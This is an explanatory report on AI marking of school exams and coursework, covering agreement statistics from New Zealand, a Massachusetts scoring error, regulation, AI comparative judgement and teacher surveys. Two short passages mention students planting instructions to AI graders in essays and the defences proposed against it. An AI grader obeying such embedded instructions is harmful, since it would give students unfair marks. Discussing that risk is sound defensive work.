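The markers didn't see the model's scores. It makes sense to spend their time on scripts near the pass mark, where a two-point error can change the result. If a model gives a strong writer 26 points and a person would have given 24, the student passes either way.

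The weakness is that the model's own score decides which scripts are close to the pass mark. If the model badly undermarks a good script, the script falls far below the pass mark, and nobody reads it unless another check flags it. Texas guards against such errors with its random sample. New Zealand had no random sample, so its agreement figures cover only the scripts that NZQA had selected as difficult or important.

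### What two reviews of the New Zealand model found

NZQA commissioned two reviews from the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER). *NZCER review of NZQA’s internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) compared the model's scores with human scores on 37,469 pieces from the first round of 2025. The second review covered 29,246 pieces from the second round of 2025 and 32,406 pieces from the live round in May 2026. The table shows averages over the four criteria, except for the last row.

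| | First round, 2025 | Second round, 2025 | Live marking, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with a person | 79.7% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Within one point | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| QWK | 0.717 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| Model's average minus human average | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Total for a piece within one point of the human total | not reported | 76.4% | 84.5% |

The first review merged scores of 0 and 1, so the first column isn't fully comparable with the others. The improvement between the second and third columns is consistent with NZQA's retraining having helped, but NZQA also chose the scripts differently and the questions changed, so Dong and Darr don't attribute the improvement to retraining alone.

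Both reviews concluded that the model was fit for use with human oversight. The first also concluded that it agreed with people more closely than two people usually agree with each other. The evidence for this is weaker, because the figure for agreement between people, a QWK of about 0.6, comes from published research and a separate trial of 3,821 essays. No two people marked the same New Zealand script, so nobody knows how closely they would have agreed.

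The reviews also measure agreement on scores but not on whether students pass, which is the decision that matters to them. About 15% of the model's totals in May 2026 differed from the human total by two or more points out of 16. The reviews don't report how many of the 10,000 students near the pass mark would have got a different result from the model than from the human marker, though NZQA has the data to work this out.

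The model marked slightly more harshly than people did, giving each piece 0.29 points less on average. That comes to between 0.4 and 0.7 points out of 32 for a student's two pieces. In the first round of 2025, this was partly because it often gave a 3 where a person gave a 4.

The model was also worse than people at telling the criteria apart. When people marked the May 2026 scripts, their scores for content, language and structure correlated with one another at 0.61 to 0.63. The model's scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, so it was close to giving one general score three times. This does little harm to the total, but it makes the separate scores a poor guide for teachers deciding what a student should work on.

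Neither review found a substantial difference in how the model treated students by gender, ethnicity or the socioeconomic background of their school. In the first review, the QWK was higher for boys (0.739) than for girls (0.674). Such a gap can come from the spread of scores in each group, and it nearly vanished in the second review (0.771 and 0.759). For the live round, the differences between groups' average scores changed by less than 0.06 points on the 0 to 4 scale from one kind of marking to the other.

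Several of the recommendations are about who reads what:

- Add a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, perhaps with two people marking each one, to show how the model does across all students.
- Let software pick out empty answers. In the second round of 2025, about a quarter of the scripts in the low-confidence group were blank.
- Check for answers that copy the question or the marking criteria, and for students who write instructions to the AI in their answers in the hope of influencing how it handles them.
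- Widen the sample of high-scoring scripts, and choose retraining examples separately for each question.
- Test the method afresh for any other subject before using it there.

The random sample is probably the most valuable of these, and it would add at most 6% to the human marking.

Another recommendation seems riskier. Because the model and people agreed so well near the pass mark, Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could either have people mark fewer of those scripts or replace blind marking with human review of the model's scores. Either change would save time, but reviewers who see the model's scores may be anchored by them. Agreement would then rise even if the model had not improved, and NZQA would lose its best measure of the model's accuracy on the scripts where it matters most. Having people mark fewer scripts without seeing the model's scores would be the safer way to save the same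 effort.

### Errors that only a reader noticed

The first New Zealand review also found a failure that averages would not have revealed. In six cases, the model's score was three points away from the human score on a scale of 1 to 4. Dong and colleagues read the essays and found that the scores differed because part of the text had gone missing before it reached the model. No student got a wrong result from the model because it wasn't yet doing the live marking. NZQA says it has since added checks that will catch such cases and allow people to mark them.

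The researchers found these errors because people had marked the same essays. In live marking, an essay that had lost half its text would probably have scored too far below the pass mark to be included in the human marking of borderline essays. The second review found that 19 of 129,624 scores differed from the human score by three or four points, and it recommends investigating such cases individually.

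A similar error reached schools in Massachusetts, which uses AI to score essays in its annual tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a temporary technical problem led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The state education department described this as one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be an average of nearly ten per district.

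A teacher in Lowell found the problem in mid-July, according to a summary of the Boston.com article. The department sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to question any that look wrong. Three essays seemed to have the wrong scores when someone in the district rescored them. One was off by one point, another by two, and the third had received 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6. Essays are marked out of 7 only in grades 3 to 5, with up to four points for developing ideas and three for standard English, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. The pupil who received the 0 was therefore about eight to eleven years old. The testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays and rechecked random batches, and the problem was resolved in early August.

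The wrong scores were 0.19% of the total. If every one of them had disagreed with a human marker's score, overall agreement would have fallen by about a fifth of a percentage point, which a daily monitoring report could easily miss. A sample of a tenth of the essays, like the one in Texas, would have included about 140 of the wrong scores. But someone would have had to check the largest gaps between machine and human scores one by one, because the average would have seemed normal. The Lowell teacher had an advantage over any statistical check because a teacher knows when a zero is out of line with a student's usual work.

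Relying on teachers to notice marking errors has limits. A teacher is much more likely to question a good writer's zero than a weak writer's, and is unlikely to report an essay that scored too high. Teachers can also only catch errors if schools receive the essays with the scores, early enough for a correction to matter.

### What the rules require of the human marker

England bans AI as the only marker of regulated qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels, and Williamson writes that Ofqual's current rules also exclude it as the primary marker. That appears to rule out the designs used in Texas, where about 70% of scores come from the engine alone, and in New Zealand, where people read only 30% of the scripts.

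The working paper relates marking to five principles that the UK government has set for regulators of AI: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. These would require an exam board to explain how a mark came about, know who is responsible for it and give students a way to challenge it. Transparency and explainability are the hardest for recent models to achieve, and Williamson warns that methods for explaining how the models arrive at a mark can be misleading. A model like New Zealand's has this problem even if its marks closely match those given by people.

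Agreement with human marks isn't enough, according to Williamson, because a machine can match them for the wrong reasons. An exam board also needs evidence that the marks reflect the skill the exam is supposed to measure, for its own students and types of question. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking under the right conditions, but finds that the current evidence doesn't support it for high-stakes qualifications in general. The risks would also grow over time, because if fewer people mark, fewer will have the expertise to check the machine, and students may learn to tailor their writing to it.

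The working paper leaves open how much human involvement is enough. People could mark every answer a second time, mark only some of them, or only monitor the statistics. Texas combines the last two. Ofqual is most supportive of using AI for quality assurance, in which people do the marking and software checks it for mistakes.

The rules for colleges that mark their own students' work lead to the review design. In *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, the awarding body NCFE tells assessors that they remain fully accountable for every mark and must review and critically evaluate what the AI produces. This makes clear who is responsible but doesn't make assessors better at catching errors. The Greek teachers knew they were giving the final score and still left about half of the error in place. Requiring assessors to write down their own mark before opening the AI's would protect students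 better, but it would lose much of the time saved.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) allows AI marking but classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, so suppliers of AI graders must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and accuracy. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though the Greek teachers' doubts about AI grading suggest that awareness is only a modest remedy.

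The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so schools and exam boards should check the date in the current text.

The Act also allows exceptions for systems that don't materially influence a decision. One example in its preamble is software that checks whether the grades a teacher has given depart from their usual pattern and flags possible inconsistencies. An AI that drafts a score for a teacher to approve would therefore probably count as high-risk, while one that only looks for anomalies in marks a teacher has already given might not.

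## Comparing scripts in pairs with AI and teacher judges

In comparative judgement, a judge looks at two scripts side by side and decides which is better, instead of giving each one a number as people and software do in Texas and New Zealand. A statistical model then turns many such decisions into a score for every script. The idea comes from the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, point out another advantage, which is that judges can't differ in leniency when they only choose the better script.

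### How decisions become scores

The usual model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each script a score v. The chance that a judge prefers script A to script B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(vA − vB) / (1 + exp(vA − vB))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%.

Suppose judges compare script A with script B four times and prefer A three times. They also compare B with C four times and prefer B three times, but never compare A with C. In the model, a 75% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). With the average score set at zero, A scores 1.10, B scores 0 and C scores −1.10. The gap between A and C is 2.20, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time.

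Counting wins can mislead. If a fourth script, D, met only C and won three times out of four, it would have the same win rate as A, but the model would put it level with B because D's opponent was weaker. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), a 2024 comparison by Liusie and colleagues found that counting wins and using the model gave almost the same results when an LLM had compared every pair, and that the model did slightly better when the LLM had compared only some pairs.

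Judges can compare only some of the pairs, because a class of 30 scripts has 435 pairs and a year group of 1,000 has 499,500. Jones and Davies say a common guideline is ten comparisons per script, which means 300 for the class. Each script then appears in 20 comparisons, since every comparison involves two scripts.

In a study of 349 Year 6 pupils (aged 10 and 11) reported by Tes, a teacher and a senior moderator gave a piece of writing the same grade 70% of the time with the statutory rubric and 88% of the time with comparative judgement. But comparative judgement involves many more judgements of each script than marking by one teacher. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher analysed GCSE English essays that people had both compared and marked several times. They concluded that the number of judgements per script could explain any advantage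 of comparing.

Comparing each script many times takes a lot of work. AQA's *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?* concludes "probably not", because the exam board had over a million GCSE English Language scripts to mark in 2019, and ten comparisons per script would require more than 10 million decisions. AI judges remove most of this work.

### Why one company gave its judging to AI

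No More Marking, an English company that runs comparative judgement for schools, used only human judges until 2025. The company says it has assessed over 3 million pieces of writing, most of them without AI, from more than 2,000 schools in England and Wales since 2017.

No More Marking first asked LLMs to give each script a mark. The AI often agreed with the average mark of a large group of teachers, but some of its other marks were baffling, according to the company's *Can you find the AI howler?*. Direct AI marks also predicted pupils' later results poorly. The company's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* puts their correlation between one assessment and the next at only 0.5, compared with 0.7 or more for human comparisons. The correlation rose when the company asked the LLMs to compare scripts instead.

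*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) also reports that studies of essays and other text have repeatedly found that comparing works better than scoring one piece at a time. But *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) warns that studies of pairwise comparison often don't test direct scoring adequately. Benton and Gallacher's result suggests that a fairer test would set 20 AI comparisons per script against an average of many direct AI scores. The company's trials of direct scoring also used older models. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) found that the best models now agree with examiners more closely than examiners agree with each other.

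Comparing scripts in pairs lets teachers and the AI add decisions to the same pool, so the company can mix the two in any proportion, whichever AI model it uses.

### The 90/10 split

No More Marking recommends that AI judges make 90% of the decisions and teachers 10%. Its *How long does it take to assess one class's essays using Comparative Judgement?* applies this split to a class of 30, with the AI making 270 of the 300 comparisons and the teacher 30. The AI therefore sees each script 18 times and the teacher sees it twice. At 30 seconds per decision, the teacher needs 15 minutes, compared with two and a half hours to make all 300 comparisons and an estimated five hours to mark with a rubric.

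The company stresses that a person still sees every piece twice, which it calls double what traditional marking offers. But the teacher has 30 seconds to look at two scripts and choose between them, so each script gets about 15 seconds per look and 30 seconds in all, compared with the ten minutes the company estimates for rubric marking. Few people could read a whole page of handwriting that fast.

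LLMs can favour whichever script comes first. In *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment*, Whittaker reports that the company has the AI make every decision twice to remove this bias. *LCES* (2025), an academic system for scoring essays by comparison, also shows the LLM each pair in both orders.

All the decisions, human and AI, go into one scale. Teachers make only two of the 20 decisions on each script, so they can't move its score far. If the AI prefers a script in 9 of 18 comparisons and the teacher prefers it both times, its win rate rises only from 50% to 55%. The teacher's decisions matter mainly as a check on the AI's. After each assessment, schools get a report listing the disagreements, but a wrong score won't change much unless someone reviews them.

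### How often the AI and teachers agree

The company publishes agreement rates for most of its projects:

| Assessment | Human decisions | Share the AI agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Year 7 trial, early 2025 (5,251 pupils, 44 schools) | 3,640 | 81% |
| Years 7 to 9, autumn 2025 (about 70,000 pieces, 177 schools) | 133,983 | 83% |
| History, autumn 2025 (just over 4,000 pupils, 25 schools) | not given | 77% |
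| One Year 9 class, 2026 (26 pupils) | 26 | 62% |

In an earlier Year 7 round with only human judges, the judges agreed with each other 87% of the time, and No More Marking usually gives about 85% as typical for writing. In August 2026 the company was still quoting 82% to 83% for its AI, although it had much more experience by then. It had used AI judges on over 200,000 pieces by late 2025 and nearly half a million by February 2026, according to its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026). Most came from England and some from the United States, and the company was about to run its first assessment with AI judges in Australia and New Zealand.

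In a reply to a reader, No More Marking explained that it counts a teacher's decision as "agreement" if the script the teacher chose has the higher final score of the pair. The final scores come mostly from the AI but include the teacher's own decisions, which raises the agreement rate slightly. Calculating the scores from the AI's decisions alone, then comparing them with the teachers' decisions, would avoid this.

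The formula implies that agreement can't get close to 100%, because many pairs of scripts are nearly equal. Jones and Davies say that scores typically have a standard deviation of about 2.5. If the scores follow a bell curve and the pairs are random, a judge whose choices obey the formula will agree with even a perfect scale only about 86% of the time, so 83% is a good result. This maximum is lower when the scripts are more alike, so an agreement rate means little unless we know how varied they were.

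The 62% agreement comes from No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*, in which a teacher in Stratford-upon-Avon made all 26 human decisions in under 20 minutes, including spoken comments for every pupil. The company attributes the low figure to the narrow range of ability in the class, which is plausible. But a teacher choosing at random would agree with the AI on at least 16 of 26 decisions about one time in six. When humans make 10% of the decisions, there are enough to validate the AI across 177 schools, but not in one class. The judging in Stratford had a reliability of 0.88, but that statistic measures how well the decisions fit a single scale, and the AI made 90% of them. An AI that always preferred the longer essay would also be very consistent, so the reliability doesn't show that its decisions were right.

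### Large disagreements

An average agreement rate of 83% could include some very bad decisions, so No More Marking also looks at the size of the disagreements. Its scale runs from about 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40. *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that in the autumn round, half of the 22,913 disagreements involved scripts no more than 15 points apart. Only 324, or 0.24% of all human decisions, involved a gap of more than 80 points.

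The company says that in all the very large disagreements it has reviewed, the teacher was wrong, having clicked the wrong button or been put off by bad handwriting. Its published examples are persuasive. But the reviewers knew which choice was the AI's, and they looked only at disagreements, so they would have missed any mistakes that the AI and the teacher both made. A better test would have outside teachers compare typed copies of a random sample of scripts without knowing what the AI had decided.

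Two other checks use pupils' results. In the 2025 trial, the scores of 2,297 pupils correlated at 0.65 with their scores from the previous September, compared with 0.58 between two earlier rounds that people had judged. In a Year 3 assessment, almost half the schools chose AI judges, and the average score was 493 in both groups. The AI judges gave fewer very high and very low scores, with a spread of 39 points compared with 46, and the company isn't sure why. The schools chose their own group, so the comparison wasn't randomised.

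Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of its AI judges, but research on the general method gives reasons for caution. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, found that LLM judges vary a lot in reliability and that the probabilities they give their choices can be inconsistent. An LLM might, for example, favour A over B and B over C, but then favour C over A. The researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone and give better judges more weight. This worked better than treating all judges equally, but they tested it on computer-generated text, not pupils' essays.

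### What the AI reads and what it rewards

The AI judges a typed transcription of each script, while teachers see the handwriting. This protects pupils with poor handwriting, but the AI sometimes improves the writing as it transcribes. In February 2026 the company described this as "imposing sense and meaning that are not in the original piece". It says it has a system to catch and correct these errors and is working on better handwriting models.

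It blames these wrong decisions on the transcription, not the judging, and still says it has found no major disagreement in which the AI judged wrongly. Knowing the cause helps its engineers, but the pupil's score is wrong either way. If all 18 AI comparisons rely on the same transcription, repeating them won't correct the error. The youngest pupils are probably most at risk, because their spelling and letter formation are the hardest to interpret.

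A more general objection is that nobody can say why a script got its score. Jones and Davies report that people already make this complaint about human comparative judgement, which leaves no marks on the page. Supporters of the method reply that rubrics can miss what makes work good, that judges can leave comments, and that researchers can test what the scores measure.

Daisy Christodoulou, the company's director of education, and Chris Wheadon, its founder, discuss that last reply in relation to the company's AI judges in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026). They accept that an AI could be perfectly reliable while measuring only essay length, and that teachers would then teach pupils to be long-winded. Against this, they cite the AI's agreement with teachers, the correlations between assessments, and a session in Australia in which scores rose with age along the curve that earlier research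 predicts.

This evidence doesn't rule out that the AI favours longer scripts. Older pupils write more, pupils who write a lot in one assessment probably do so in the next, and teachers often prefer longer pieces too. A direct test would be to count how often the AI picks the longer script when teachers consider the two equally good.

A related worry is that pupils could game the AI judges. When a reader asked whether a pupil could write an instruction to the AI into an essay, the company replied that a teacher sees every script twice and can flag such attempts, and that schools can warn pupils of this. The teacher has to flag the script, because choosing the other one isn't enough. A script that won all 18 AI comparisons and lost both human ones would still have a win rate of 90%. Christodoulou writes of trying to think like a hacker and finding no systematic way to fool the judges. That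 is reassuring, but paying people to try would be a stronger test.

### When teachers stop seeing pupils' work

The recommended split is only a default. In the 2025 trial, the 3,640 human decisions gave each script an average of about 1.4 looks, rather than the default two. In the larger autumn round, the average was nearly four, presumably because some schools chose to do more of the judging themselves.

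One school that had used the company for several years commented on the February 2026 post that it now planned to use AI for no more than half of the judging of its young writers. It wanted to catch more transcription errors, and its teachers had seen so few pieces that they found it hard to tell how the year group was progressing. At 50%, judging a class of 30 would take teachers 75 minutes instead of 15, and they would look at each script ten times.

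No More Marking responds in *AI assessments for KS3 English Literature* that maths teachers spend less time marking than English teachers but know their pupils just as well, and that the time English teachers spend writing comments is less valuable than the time they spend reading. The comparison with maths is weak because a maths teacher can see from a few wrong answers what a pupil hasn't understood, while an English teacher has to read the essay.

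Schools can also let the AI do all the judging. The company doesn't recommend this as a default, but suggests it for redrafts or when a school needs results very quickly. Christodoulou and Wheadon want to keep people involved to check the AI and to make sure teachers engage with pupils' writing. Ofqual's rules would forbid AI-only judging in a regulated qualification.

### Fitting comparisons to a mark scheme

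Comparative judgement ranks pupils against each other, so its scores don't show whether the best script in a class is good. No More Marking's *How is a scaled score calculated?* explains that a school chooses the lowest and highest scores, and the software stretches the results to fit. The top pupil in a weak class would therefore get the top score. National assessments avoid this by comparing scripts from different schools, and researchers sometimes add scripts that already have official grades.

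Mock exams for GCSEs need marks that follow the exam board's mark scheme, so in summer 2026 No More Marking tried a different hybrid, Double Marker, with Year 10 pupils (aged 14 and 15) at 14 schools. As the company describes it, AI judges first compare the answers within each school. The company then has a fifth of each school's scripts compared with scripts from other schools, which puts all the schools on one scale. Next, teachers mark a sample with the official mark scheme, without seeing the AI's result, and software adjusts the whole scale to match their marks. If a teacher's mark is far from the AI's, the system flags it for a senior marker, who can override the AI.

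According to No More Marking's *Double Marker*, each teacher marks the equivalent of six or seven scripts, and the company filled all 50 places for a second round in autumn 2026. This arrangement gives teachers' marks real influence on everyone's results, unlike the 90/10 split. Because the teachers mark blind, the AI's marks can't anchor theirs.

Adjusting the scale can correct an AI that is too harsh or too generous overall. It can't fix the order of two pupils the AI has ranked the wrong way round, unless a teacher marks one of them and the system flags the difference. The company calls the pilot very successful, but its evidence is that heads of department found the marks accurate and teachers liked having less marking to do. Since teachers marked the sample blind, the company could also publish how much their marks differed from the AI's on scripts left out of the adjustment.

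## What teachers and students say about AI scores

Much of the evidence on AI marking in schools, like the evidence for Double Marker, is opinion, gathered from sources ranging from interviews with a few volunteers to polls of thousands. Opinions don't show whether a score is right, but they matter because a teacher who distrusts a score will mark the work again or stop using the tool.

### A pilot in Washington State

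In spring 2025, 19 teachers in the Puget Sound area tried the grading feature of Colleague AI, an online platform for schools, in a seven-week pilot. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how they used it and what they thought of it. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform. The teachers were volunteers. According to *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), a fuller report on the pilot, they were paid, and 57% of the participants had never used AI for assessment.

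The researchers asked each teacher to set two pieces of work that fitted their normal lessons. The AI could draft a rubric, score the work and comment on it. The teacher decided whether students could read the AI's comments and try again, and then returned a grade and comments of their own. Students in 33 classes handed in 936 pieces. The researchers used interviews, group discussions, the platform's logs and a survey that 13 of the 19 teachers completed.

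In the interviews, teachers praised the speed and detail of the AI's comments and treated them as a first draft. They trusted its scores much less. A marine biology teacher found that the AI had marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10, although the assignment was worth 10 points. An engineering teacher saw it take off points for things that weren't in the rubric. Teachers wanted to make the final decision on every grade, and one compared the AI to a new TA whose work still needs checking.

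Teachers were less positive about the comments in the survey than in the interviews. In the survey, 57% found them clear and useful, 24% called them vague or unhelpful, and 18% called them incorrect or misleading. Among 13 teachers, that is about seven who found the comments useful and five or six who didn't, so the researchers' conclusion that teachers "consistently valued" them is too strong.

The distrust of scores also rests on a few vivid complaints. When the researchers sorted the teachers' remarks by theme, 29 were about trouble setting up assignments, 10 were about the need for human oversight, and only two were about inconsistent grading. These counts are a crude measure of what matters to teachers, but they suggest that many struggled with the software before they could form a view of its scores. The complaints date from spring 2025, and a better-built tool with a newer model might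 not provoke them.

The students' views come from their teachers, because the researchers didn't speak to any students. An English teacher said the class loved getting a grade and comments quickly instead of after the usual two or three weeks, but some students were confused when a warm comment came with a low score. A science teacher asked a class whether the AI could grade all their work, and everyone said no. They wanted the teacher to read it and see their jokes and emotions, though they liked the idea of an AI grade as a check before handing work in. The science teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than their own. The unanimous answer is weak evidence, because students may find it hard to tell a teacher that they would rather have a machine grade their work.

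In their 2026 test of four models on Massachusetts answers, Tian and colleagues report that teachers and students showed "strong acceptance" of AI comments but were sceptical of AI scores. These opinions come from the 2025 pilot, so they are not a second piece of evidence. The 2026 paper's own analysis covers only how closely the models' scores matched human ones.

### How many teachers mark with AI

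Large polls show whether the pilot's teachers were unusual. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* reports an international survey of lower secondary teachers, and Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) covers the United States. For England, Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* uses data from the polling app Teacher Tapp, and the National Education Union's *State of education* reports a survey of its members. Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* describes a YouGov poll for Bett, an education technology show. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) describes a poll by TPT, a marketplace for teaching materials.

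| Who answered | When | Use AI to mark or grade | As a share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower secondary teachers, average across OECD countries | 2024 | 26% of those who used AI in the past year | about 9% |
| More than 2,000 US teachers | April 2025 | 16%, at least once a month | 16% |
| 8,000 to 10,000 teachers in England | November–December 2025 | 46% of those who have used AI | about 40% |
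| 9,408 union members in English state schools | February 2026 | 7% | 7% |
| 1,033 UK teachers | 2026 | 8% of those who use AI | 8% at most |
| 11,500 teachers and other school staff worldwide | 2026 | 4% | 4% |

Five of the six figures put the share of teachers who mark with AI between one in 25 and one in six. The exception is Teacher Tapp's 46%, which is hard to believe. Two other polls in the same country within a few months found 7% and 8%. Wespieser also writes that this use "remains more limited in depth", leaves marking out of the article's summary of common uses, and concludes that most use does not involve marking. The 46% may include any help with marking, such as writing a mark scheme, or it may be a mistake.

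Question wording explains some of the other differences. The union asked members what they use AI for and let them tick several answers, while Gallup asked how often teachers used AI for each task. A teacher who tried AI grading once in September could tick that use in the union's survey but wouldn't count towards Gallup's 16%.

Many teachers use AI, but few use it for marking. The share of the union's members who use it for work rose from 53% to 76% in a year, but even among secondary teachers, the share who use it for marking rose only from 6% to 10%. In one US district described in the American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026), 94% of educators use AI in some way, but scoring, giving feedback and analysing student work are among the less common uses.

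Even in Singapore, where about three quarters of teachers use AI, only 34% of those teachers assess or mark with it, according to Stomp's *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers*. Twice as many (69%) use it to write feedback to students or messages to parents. This is consistent with the pilot, in which teachers preferred the AI's comments to its scores, although the survey question doesn't separate feedback from messages to parents. In New Zealand, only 14% of teachers who use AI mark with it, School News reports.

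Few schools seem to forbid teachers from grading with AI. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers, conducted in February and March 2026, in which 58% said they had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who had, 36% said the guidance encouraged them to use AI and 10% said it discouraged them. That 10% was the highest for any of the ten tasks in the survey, but it is too low to explain why so few teachers mark with AI.

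These questions measure whether teachers use AI, which is a poor measure of whether they trust it. A teacher may let AI score a practice quiz but not decide report card grades. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 57% of teachers who used AI to grade or give feedback said it improved the quality of that work. But teachers who found that it made the work worse had probably stopped using it, so the result would leave them out. The Greek teachers answered a more direct question, and on average they leaned against letting AI grade.

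### What usage logs record

Logs from AI platforms don't depend on people's memory or on how questions are worded. A Stanford researcher who worked on one set of logs told GovTech that "humans are flawed at reporting our own behavior accurately".

In *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms*, Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs from 2,891 teachers in 12 districts who used Colleague AI, the platform in the Washington pilot, between September and December 2025. Lesson planning made up 60% to 99% of use, depending on the district. Grading was one of several features that made up the rest, along with others such as image generation and an AI tutor. These figures probably understate grading, because the researchers count every conversation with the platform's chatbot as planning, and a teacher can paste an essay into the chatbot and ask for a grade.

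Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues avoided that problem in *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions* by having an AI model classify what teachers typed. They studied more than 150,000 messages that 4,400 teachers sent to SchoolAI, another platform, in October 2024. Assessment and feedback, which includes writing quizzes as well as grading, was one of three topics that each accounted for 11% to 17% of the messages, well behind curriculum and content at about 40%. SchoolAI also had a dedicated essay-grading assistant, but no more than 12% of the teachers used any one specialised assistant. Those who used the essay grader typically sent it ten messages per conversation, presumably because they pasted in one student's work at a time.

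Marking makes up a larger share of activity among enthusiasts. *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, by Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues, covers 87,000 US educators who were in the top 5% of the platform's users and had visited it on at least 52 days. Writing Feedback, which comments on a piece of student writing, was their third most used tool and accounted for about 10% of conversations among middle and high school teachers. Its popularity matches the pilot teachers' preference for comments, but it doesn't show how many of the MagicSchool teachers would let the platform set a grade.

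University staff seem to delegate more. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025 in which people with university email addresses did educators' work. Assessing students made up 7% of them. Anthropic classed 48.9% of the grading conversations as automation, meaning the person handed the task over instead of working through it with Claude. Only managing finances and fundraising had a higher share. Yet 22 early adopters of AI on the staff of Northeastern University, surveyed by Anthropic, rated grading as the task AI did worst.

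The two results that Anthropic calls a disconnect come from different people. The Northeastern staff who thought AI graded badly may never have graded with it, and the people who handed grading to Claude may have thought it did well. The category behind the 48.9% also includes keeping student records, routine work that most people would happily delegate. Anthropic also can't see what happened after a conversation ended, so it can't distinguish a lecturer who compared Claude's grade with their own from one who copied it into the gradebook.

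The polls measure how many teachers use AI for a task, while the logs measure the share of conversations about it. If one teacher in ten grades with AI, but only a tenth of those teachers' conversations are about grading, grading will be 1% of the log. Both the polls and the logs show that teachers use AI far more for planning than for grading.

### Would a more accurate AI change teachers' minds?

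Teachers give several reasons for keeping AI away from grades, and better accuracy would answer some of them much more fully than others.

Of the concerns about AI scores, fairness is the one that greater accuracy would do most to address. Marking one student out of 20 and another out of 10 is an error that developers can fix. Bias is harder to remove. About four in ten teachers in the OECD survey agreed that AI may amplify biases, reinforce students' misconceptions or compromise privacy. Tian and colleagues cite research at ETS in which ChatGPT scored the writing of Asian American students an average of 1.1 points below human markers on a six-point scale, compared with 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students. Adding 0.9 to every score would make the AI far more accurate overall but still leave Asian American students 0.2 points too low on average. A school therefore needs accuracy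 figures for each group of students, both for the AI and for its human markers, who may also be biased.

More accurate AI would also help with the complaint that it saves no time. Among English teachers who had never used AI for schoolwork, 35% told Teacher Tapp that it wouldn't save time because they would have to check its output, and 56% had concerns about its reliability. A maths teacher in the Washington pilot said that unless the comments match what they would have written, "I have to re-do it anyway". A more accurate AI would need fewer corrections, but it would save reading time only if teachers checked less, which they couldn't safely do without evidence about its errors.

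Another objection is that the AI doesn't know the student or the class. Some of the missing context is about the work, such as what the class has covered so far. The engineering teacher in the pilot complained that the AI applied standards beyond the students' current level, but a teacher can specify that level in the rubric. Other missing context is about the student's life, such as the illnesses the Greek teachers mentioned. This affects what a teacher should do about a score, not how accurate the score is. The objection carries little weight in public exams, where markers know nothing about the candidate.

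Teachers who feel responsible for a grade may want to review it even when the AI is accurate. Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, came back from two days of field trips in 2024 to about 450 ungraded assignments and built an AI grading tool. Swanson (2026) explains in *I Built an AI Grading Tool* that it could send students a grade and comment without any teacher looking at them. Then a student said that an encouraging comment had motivated him to redo an assignment. Swanson had neither written nor seen the comment. Nothing in it was wrong, but the student mistakenly thought that a teacher had judged his work. Swanson removed the feature in April 2026. The AI still drafts every grade and comment, but Swanson now reviews each one before a student sees it.

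This is the review design, so anchoring is again a problem. Swanson writes that review must mean checking the work against the rubric, and "can't mean glancing at a score and clicking approve". That standard is right, but a dashboard that lets a teacher return a whole set of drafts in one pass makes it easy to approve scores without checking the work. If teachers object that nobody has judged the work, they should want evidence that reviewers are judging it.

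A Northeastern professor told Anthropic that students pay for the professor's time, not the AI's. The professor also objected to the AI's accuracy, having tried it on papers and found the results "not good enough". People who object for several reasons may not know which objections they would still hold if the AI improved.

AI marking also raises concerns about the relationship between teacher and student. The science students wanted their teacher to see their jokes. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, argues that feedback is one of the main ways students get access to a lecturer's expertise, which is what they came to university for. A more accurate AI would not resolve the students' complaint, because they want their teacher to read their work.

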